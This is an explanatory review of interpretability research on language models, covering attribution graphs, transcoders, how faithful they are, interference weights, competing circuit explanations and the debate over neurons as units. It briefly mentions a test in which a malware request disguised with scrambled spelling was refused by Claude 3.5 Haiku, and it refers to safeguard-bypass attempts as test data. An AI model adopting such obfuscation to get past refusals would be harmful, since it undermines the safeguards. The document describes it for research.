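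Researchers group features according to what they want to explain. One group for Michael Jordan included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They acknowledge that grouping is partly subjective and probably loses information. A simplified diagram built from these groups is therefore partly the researcher's interpretation, whereas the edges of the full graph are calculated with a formula.

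### How the model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the acronym of a fictional organisation. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG", assigning it a probability of 99.2%.

Three paths in the simplified graph start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place: D first, A second and G third. The D and A features feed into "say DA", and all three letter features contribute to "say DAG", which raises the score of the output. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the end of the prompt. Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the output. Other features that are active inside an acronym or after an initial N promote continuing the acronym.

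When the researchers reversed the features for "Group", the model's most likely answer changed to "ADA", which fits the proposed role of that path.

The full graph in *Circuit Tracing* is more complicated than the diagram. The two strongest edges into one "say DA" feature come from features for "Digital" (0.098) and "Analytics" (0.083), as expected, but the third comes from an error node (0.071). The strongest edge into one "say DAG" feature is negative (−0.153) and more than twice the size of any positive edge into that feature. It comes from a feature for "n" at the start of a word, and the diagram omits it. The three paths are therefore a selection from the graph, though this doesn't make them wrong.

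The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although its initial is the letter already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by affecting which tokens the attention heads attend to. Their method cannot show this because it fixes the attention weights in advance.

### What a graph leaves out

Holding the attention weights fixed can leave the most important step out of an attribution graph. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", language models complete it with "Sally". Earlier research found that certain attention heads make this possible by attending to the word that came after a previous "Aunt". The attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", not how attention picked out that word.

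The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further manual analysis found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they were crucial to the answer.

Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that something suppressed the features for being unable to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found those features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

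Finally, error nodes sometimes dominate a graph. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

### Tracing attention

The attention weights can also be divided among features. A head scores each earlier position by combining two vectors, one from the current position and one from the earlier position. If *x* and *y* are the activations at the two positions and *W* is a matrix of the head's weights, the score is

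*x*ᵀ*Wy*

If both activations are sums of features, the score is a sum with one term for every pair of features, plus terms for the reconstruction errors. In the Aunt Sally example, a large term could come from the pair "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". With 100 active features at each position, though, a single head has 10,000 pairs for every position it could attend to. A high score for one position also reduces the attention weights on the others.

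*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) presents a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. This addresses the largest gap in the original method, but it also adds even more parts to interpret.

### Open tools

In May 2025, a team from Anthropic's fellowship programme and Decode Research released *circuit-tracer*, a free library for building these graphs. Anthropic's announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Anyone can use Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, to make graphs without writing code. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint study by Lindsey and colleagues.

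The library at first supported only small models. The *circuit-tracer* documentation and Decode Research's *Releases* for 2026 list a wider range.

| Model | Parameters | Transcoders available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | Per-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
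| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer, and some cross-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

Most of these models have only per-layer transcoders, which generally give longer and less complete graphs. In the joint study's tests on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. All the models have public weights, which the method requires, and are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

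Software bugs can also affect the graphs. In January 2026, Decode Research fixed one that had made error nodes too large in graphs built with one type of transcoder, including some for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Anyone relying on an older graph of this type would need to regenerate it.

Neuronpedia still offered the tool in November 2026. Earlier that year, it had launched a version from OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, that also traces attention.

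## Whether an attribution graph shows the network's own steps

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model rather than the network. The error corrections guarantee that the two match on the prompt under study, so the match doesn't show that they take the same steps. To test whether the network takes the steps in the graph, researchers have to change something and check whether the network responds as the graph predicts.

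### Predicted and actual effects

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. A feature's total influence on the output, calculated from the graph, predicted the change in the network's output better than its direct edge to the output did. Both predicted the change better than the feature's strength did.

The researchers also measured how each ablation affected later features. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked every effect correctly. Some of this substantial agreement is automatic, because the researchers calculate each edge from the network's own weights with attention held fixed, and they hold attention fixed during the ablation too. If feature A has an edge to feature B, ablating A almost has to change B as predicted. The test is more informative about later effects, such as whether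 the change in B goes on to affect a third feature and the output. The correlation also leaves out the signs of the effects, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly distinguishes features that promote a target from features that suppress it.

In a stricter test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the network, then compared the residual stream's response in each. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. On the usual definition of that error, predicting no change would score 1. The errors compounded from layer to layer. The replacement model's response drifted gradually in direction, but its size could become badly wrong, possibly because the model holds the normalization divisors fixed. Larger dictionaries did not improve the match, and the largest ones did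 slightly worse, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs better.

The interventions in the case studies mostly had the expected effects, but these tests were coarser. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, checked only the direction of the effects, and chose the layers where the change had the greatest effect. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers made their values negative instead, sometimes at several times the original strength. In the acronym example, reversing the feature for saying "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect until they set it to minus five times its original value. Such results show that a feature can push the output in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence of how much it contributes in an ordinary run.

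### Adding 36 and 59

Addition allows a sharper test because a wrong answer can show which part of the calculation failed. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. In simplified form, the graph has two routes to this answer. One tracks the final digits. In this route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "6 plus 9" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. The other route tracks rough size and leads to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two routes single out 95.

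If the network works this way, damaging one route should leave the other intact. Ameisen and colleagues reversed each group of features in turn.

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| A number ending in 6 | The final-digit route weakens, the size route mostly survives, and the model answers 98 |
| A number ending in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| The rough size of either number | The size route weakens and the final-digit route survives |
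| "6 plus 9" | The model's answers spread over a range of about 5 |

The answer 98 has the right tens digit and the wrong final digit, as expected from the graph. The 8 is only weak evidence that the model used the remaining 9 twice, even though 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should make the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The researchers also warn against reading much into the particular digits.

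The experiment is good evidence that the two routes are separate, since damaging one left the other mostly intact. It doesn't show that the graph captures the whole procedure, which would have to account for the 1 as well as the 8.

### A transcoder that memorizes an input

When a graph's predictions fail in a real model, it is hard to tell what went wrong because nobody knows the true steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, therefore studied a network whose steps are known. It replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

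|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of whose numbers were zero, learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that was active on this input and produced the whole answer at once. Its ordinary features for the first three numbers changed so that they were no longer active on this input. The transcoder had memorized the input, although the network computes its answer the same way as for any other input.

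The sparsity penalty favours the memory feature because it handles the repeated input with one active unit, while the ordinary features need three. In Olah's experiments, memorization depended on how often the input was repeated multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

An example with invented weights shows how such a transcoder can produce exactly the right outputs on common inputs while calculating them differently from the network. Suppose the memory feature has strength ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and adds that amount to all three outputs. The ordinary feature for the first number is ReLU(*x*₁ − 0.6*x*₂ − 0.6*x*₃), and those for the other two follow the same pattern.

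| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output | Transcoder features active |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 |

If nearly all inputs resemble the first two rows, the transcoder's average error will be tiny. But an attribution graph for (1, 1, 1) would show all three inputs contributing to each output, even though each output in the network depends only on the corresponding input.

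The third row suggests a way to detect the problem. Lowering the first input by 0.1 should change only the first output, but in the transcoder it changes all three. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the network's Jacobian and the transcoder's. Calculating both tables in full would take a lot of computation, so training compares the effects of small changes in random directions, which gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memory feature but left some ordinary features slightly distorted.

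Olah presents this as a promising direction rather than a solution. A transcoder could keep the penalty low by using features that are barely active but have large weights, which would correct its Jacobian without making its steps more faithful. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable in a real network. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, activating it makes the MLP slightly sensitive to those other things, and a good explanation should probably leave out that sensitivity.

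Real transcoders differ from the MLPs they imitate. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B and found that most of the agreement came from transcoder features that closely copy single MLP neurons. The other features agreed much less. Some of this gap could be the kind of mismatch that Olah considers harmless, so the gap doesn't show how many of the other features are misleading.

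### A transcoder that skips a step

Olah suggests that transcoders can't differ too much from the network's own steps, in part because they have to predict the correct result after every layer. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list by different methods, but if their lists also had to match after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm.

This constraint is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, which can predict a layer's output with features that read a much earlier layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how this can hide a step. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

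(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of a pair is true. The first layer has four neurons. One computes ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), which is 1 if *a* is true and *b* is false, and 0 otherwise. The other three do the same for *b* without *a*, *c* without *d*, and *d* without *c*. The second layer has one neuron, which adds these four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Its output is 1 if exactly one input in each pair is true, and 0 otherwise.

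The researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoder's second-layer features read the four intermediate values, as the network does. With enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder never activated a second-layer feature.

Instead, the transcoder learned a lookup table of eight features that read the original inputs. Four each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected when the two inputs in one of the pairs were the same, and cancelled the corresponding values. A graph built from this transcoder would show the inputs producing the final answer directly, but in the network, the second layer computes that answer from the intermediate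 values, and removing its neuron destroys the answer.

The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because it increases very little when a feature writes to additional layers. For each active feature, the penalty depends on the combined length of all its decoder directions. Suppose each direction has length 1, the feature's strength is 1, and λ and *c* are both 1. The penalty is then tanh(√2) = 0.89 for a single feature that writes to two layers, and 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 for two features that write to one layer each. For ten layers, the penalty is 1.00 with a single feature and 7.62 with ten. A lookup table may need many more features in the dictionary, but only those active on a given input add to the penalty.

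The researchers suggest penalizing features separately for each layer they write to, or limiting them to writing to the next few layers, but had not tested either idea. Someone else had tried a version of the penalty while training transcoders for Qwen3 and reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

### Evidence from language models

A lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impossible to learn for a language model's far more varied inputs. The researchers therefore looked for signs of the same shortcut in real models. In GPT-2, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, contributions in the per-layer graphs came about equally from all layers, but nearly all those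 in the cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers.

This fits the theory, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder would also favour early layers to some extent, because one early feature can stand for a signal that the network merely repeats. It is difficult to tell repetition from computation. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, for example, Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer graphs contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this loop, so if the loop exists in the network, that graph has left out part of the computation.

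The most specific evidence comes from a phrase in the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase correctly, but the two kinds of transcoder suggest different explanations. The per-layer graph contains features for present-tense verbs in lists and others that promote words like "sell" and "sale", which suggests that the model applies general grammar, with some memorized knowledge of the licence. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb features and traces the answer almost directly to the licence's words. This suggests that the model has simply memorized the text.

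The researchers tested whether the verb features are specific to the licence. The features were active as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them moderately made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorized. These results are good evidence that the model can use general grammar in this kind of sentence, and that the cross-layer graph leaves something out. They don't prove the rest of the per-layer account, because an intervention can work by a route that the model doesn't normally use, as the MLP patching experiments on GPT-2 showed. The researchers accept that the cross-layer account could still be right.

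### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

In an online discussion of this work, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1, where the lookup table might fail. One of the researchers agreed that the test would be useful but thought faithfulness required more. Two networks could multiply correctly on every possible input, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. An explanation that attributed one network's method to the other would predict every answer correctly but be wrong about how the network reached it.

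This disagreement is smaller than it looks once interventions are considered. The two multiplication methods would produce different errors if someone interrupted them halfway. The cross-layer graph of the toy network predicts every answer correctly, but wrongly implies that the network could do without its second-layer neuron. Anyone who used the graph to decide which part to remove or repair would get the wrong result, even on inputs that the transcoder had seen in training. A graph can therefore be right about every input and fail a practical test, so the reader's standard is too narrow if it covers only new inputs. If two accounts also agreed about every possible intervention, it would be much harder to say how they differed.

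### Gaps that perturbation tests may miss

Even a faithful transcoder produces an incomplete graph, and the usual perturbation tests detect some gaps better than others.

| Gap | What the graph can get wrong | Whether a perturbation test would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Error nodes | The graph treats the unexplained part as fixed, although in the network it can respond to earlier changes | Partly: predictions may fail, but the failure doesn't identify the missing step |
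| Attention | The graph shows what information moved, but not why | No, if the test also holds attention fixed |
| Inactive features | The graph omits features that something suppressed, and backups that could switch on | Only if researchers know which features to look for |
| Pruning | The graph omits many weak contributions that may add up | Partly: the whole network still responds, but nobody can trace its response to the omitted parts |
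| Grouping | One box may contain features with different roles | No, if researchers change the whole group together |

Attention is the most serious of these gaps for perturbation tests, because a graph can pass them without including the step that decides the answer, as in the multiple-choice example.

Comparing similar prompts, as with Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", helps researchers find inactive features when they already suspect what might have been active. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for features that become active after a single ablation, which might find suppressed features without a prior guess.

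The completeness scores for full graphs don't apply to the simplified diagrams in published case studies, which are what most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for. The diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that identify a prompt as a maths problem.

### Connections that do not help

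An edge in an attribution graph can be part of the network's actual arithmetic without being a useful step in what the network has learned. Features that share the residual stream can affect each other just because their directions overlap. Researchers call these connections interference weights if they have no useful effect or make the model's predictions worse.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear example from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN" at the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the model's predictions worse.

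Following the strongest contribution along each path also doesn't explain the correct answer, "E". The highest-scoring continuation is "Mrs" on the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" on the attention path, and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" ranks first overall because it is the only continuation with a fairly high score on all three paths.

Turner and colleagues expanded the model into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, then estimated how much each one changed the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects raised the prediction loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Weight size was a much poorer guide to which connections could be removed with little effect.

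These results give some support to attribution graphs, because the connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful. But among connections with moderate effects, some were helpful and others harmful, and removing interference did not leave a simple network. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections improved the model's predictions on average, which implies that even this tiny model has far more useful connections than a person could read.

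*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) says that avoiding interference was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. But a graph for one prompt can still include interference between features that are both active. An unexpected edge may therefore be noise that the network tolerates rather than a sign of a hidden mechanism, and the graph alone doesn't show which.

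### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one explanation can pass the same tests, even without interference or transcoder errors. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output.

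In one network, 85 circuits each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. For example, XOR can mean "*a* or *b*, but not both" or "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", which use different intermediate steps.

The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when they swapped in values from other inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. So even when an explanation passes an intervention test every time, a different algorithm can pass it too.

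The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

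These counts probably exceed the number of truly different mechanisms, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by one unimportant connection. A circuit also only has to give the right final answer, while a transcoder has to meet the stricter standard of approximating every MLP's output. But researchers still choose the transcoder, the pruning threshold and the groups, and in the licence example the choice of transcoder alone changed the explanation.

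Studies suggest that language models have this problem too, not just toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative explanations were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

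*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found in the same model can overlap little when researchers resample the data. Some of this variation may be noise that better estimates would remove, so it doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether differing circuits were just different descriptions of the same computation, and found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

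### Narrowing the choice

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. The cross-layer toy model gives a stronger reason to doubt choosing by simplicity, because the pressure for sparsity in that model favoured the wrong explanation over the right one.

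A better option is to test what an explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest adopting stricter rules from the theory of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify every exclusion with a causal test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar requirement into training. The method splits a network's weights into many small parts and trains the split so that only a few parts are necessary on any input. An adversarial search finds the combination of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal does the most damage, and training penalizes that damage. The cross-layer explanation of the toy network would fail such a test because it gives the second layer no role, even though removing that layer destroys the answer.

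Bushnaq and colleagues have applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, so it is unclear how well it would work on a large commercial model. In the meantime, researchers can check whether an explanation still holds after several changes, such as a new seed, another type of transcoder, a different kind of ablation and prompts outside the original analysis.

How far researchers need to narrow down competing explanations depends on their purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may accept several explanations that work equally well. But someone who wants to know whether Gemma recited the software licence from memory or applied general grammar needs evidence that rules out one of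 the two accounts. A graph that fits the output cannot provide that evidence.

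## Whether single neurons would serve as better units

Many of the doubts about features and graphs arise because researchers train a second network to supply the parts of the explanation. In 2026, several groups argued that this second network is unnecessary because people can read the model's own MLP neurons. In outline, the argument is:

- Neurons are parts of the network itself, whereas features belong to a model trained to imitate it.
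- With better tools, people can work out what most neurons do.
- On any one input, the network does most of its work through a small share of its neurons.
- Researchers should therefore explain networks in terms of neurons.

Neurons can be poor units of explanation even though they are, by definition, parts of the network. If a network spreads a concept over many neurons, each one explains little. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports this problem in AlexNet, an early image network. Explanations based on principal components were both more complete and easier to interpret than those based on neurons.

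The argument also applies only to MLPs, since the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition in both places would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be good units for the MLPs, but the stream would still need some other description.

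### Neurons with two poles

In most current models, a neuron is more complicated than the ReLU neurons described earlier. It calculates two scores from the residual stream, *g* and *u*, and its activation is

*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and *g* acts as a gate. If *g* is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when *u* is 2 and about −5.7 when *u* is −2. If *g* is −3 and *u* is 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about −0.3. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the stream. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. These are called the neuron's two poles, and researchers usually interpret each separately.

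### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Earlier comparisons suggested that a circuit needs far more neurons than features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that much of this gap arose because the comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons instead of the hidden neurons themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the hidden neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller.

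The researchers tested subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributes to this preference. On 40 new pairs, they let only the highest-ranked neurons, called the circuit, run normally and set the rest to their average values. If the preference were 4 in the full network, 0 with every neuron averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit running, the circuit would retain 95% of it. They also ran the reverse test, in which removing only the circuit should destroy the preference. Circuits of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits of sparse autoencoder features were not noticeably smaller.

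The result also depended on RelP, a better way of estimating contributions. Like an attribution graph, RelP holds attention weights and normalization divisors fixed. A gated neuron multiplies two scores, and RelP also avoids counting their product twice. If the scores are 3 and 2, multiplying each by its gradient credits each with the whole product of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6.

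These circuits explain why the model gives "have" a higher probability than "has", but not why it predicts a verb at all. Setting all but the 200 neurons to their average values keeps much of what the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the version of Llama trained to follow instructions names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large contributions, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". An earlier study had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same six groups in a different model.

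Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. Across 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron alone switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

Finding the same steps in two models with two kinds of unit is good evidence that the steps are real. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because they were readable, so the diagram shows little about the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

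### The classic evidence for superposition

The belief that neurons are unreadable comes partly from a few famous examples in image networks. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find these examples and now thinks they were misread. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presents this as a working hypothesis.

One of these neurons, in the network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes the new interpretation that the neuron detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face and jets of flame, and that round shapes suppress it. A car feature also seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Under the new interpretation, those neurons detect symmetrical-looking objects that face the camera, which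 can be dogs or cars.

According to 高, Cammarata also cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons had a broader but coherent function, such as detecting curves and rings at any angle, whereas on a simple reading of the superposition hypothesis they should have become mixtures of unrelated things.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because networks in the toy models described earlier used superposition only for concepts that were usually absent. Curves appear in most photographs, so a layer of curve detectors might behave this way even if the superposition hypothesis is right. Squeezing a layer that stores rare facts would be a stronger test.

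For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. They suggest that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable.

Cammarata warns against treating these percentages as precise, because they change with the threshold for weak activations and with how broadly one defines a job. Cammarata argues that neurons grow by "recursive generalization", adding related uses one at a time. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

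The explanation is also flexible, because a determined reader can connect almost any two ideas through small steps. Tracking a neuron through training, as Cammarata does, gives better evidence because it shows whether the network took those steps. It would also help to know how often judges see a single job in uses drawn at random from different neurons. Even if the explanation is right, a strong activation of the "iy" neuron doesn't show which of its uses is present. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published two months before the essay, presents the older view that each neuron contributes to several features and that its role changes with context.

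### What descriptions of neurons predict

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP consists of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each one, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

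- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. This recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be restored.
- A model used the description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

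The 95% figure is the least informative, because random text is easy to reject even with a poor description. The simulation is a stricter test, because it checks whether the description captures what matters to the model's predictions. Writing record-breaking texts is also hard with a wrong description, but success doesn't reveal uses that the description omits.

None of these three figures shows that neurons are better units than random directions in the same neurons' activation space. If random directions could be described equally well, good scores would be no reason to prefer neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but the headline description scores have no such baseline.

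That analysis groups a neuron's activations into "modes" by which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and that their descriptions of neurons work best for strong activations.

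*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron's effect on the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output both for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have little in common, and an automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, but the neuron's effect on the output is easy to state.

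In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so if that vector mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would tend to write both whenever it was strongly active. But the finding concerns outputs, so it doesn't show that a neuron is active for only one reason. For example, someone who used the John neuron to detect discussion of the Bible would also get passages about hacking.

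Facts pose another difficulty for using single neurons as units, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. They argue that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still read how the model recalls it. That answers the objection that facts spread across many neurons are unreadable, but researchers would still have to study many neurons together to explain or remove a single fact.

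The results may also depend on the test texts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks how well Goodfire's descriptions work on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description based on ordinary text may fail in these unfamiliar cases, where explanations are most needed. The objection applies equally to labels for learned features.

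### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues also tested how much of the model has to run on each token. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a few strong activations.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the test left one expert untouched because it runs on every token. Counting that shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brought the share needed for the same loss down to 12%.

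The critic then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the three other families that don't use mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

A circuit of 200 neurons is enough to explain one choice between two verb forms, while the model needs 286,000 neurons to keep nearly all its predictions intact. A defender of neurons as units can reasonably argue that nobody needs to read every neuron to answer a specific question. But the larger count shows that "sparse" doesn't mean short enough for a person to read, and on this measure models get harder to read in full as they grow.

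### Transcoders rediscover many neurons

Many of the features that transcoders learn are nearly copies of single neurons, so the two kinds of unit partly overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both have cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were rare in early layers.

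They were also much more likely to recur when the researchers trained a transcoder with a different seed. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In a dictionary of a million features, 22,000 recurred, but fewer than half of these were neuron features. Large dictionaries therefore seem to find some other repeatable structure as well, although the paper concludes that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

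Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only the most active neurons in each layer preserved the model's predictions less well than transcoders did. Once they trained a linear correction to the output, this method preserved predictions better than transcoders, though the neurons still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. This version of the neuron approach therefore still requires training a small model.

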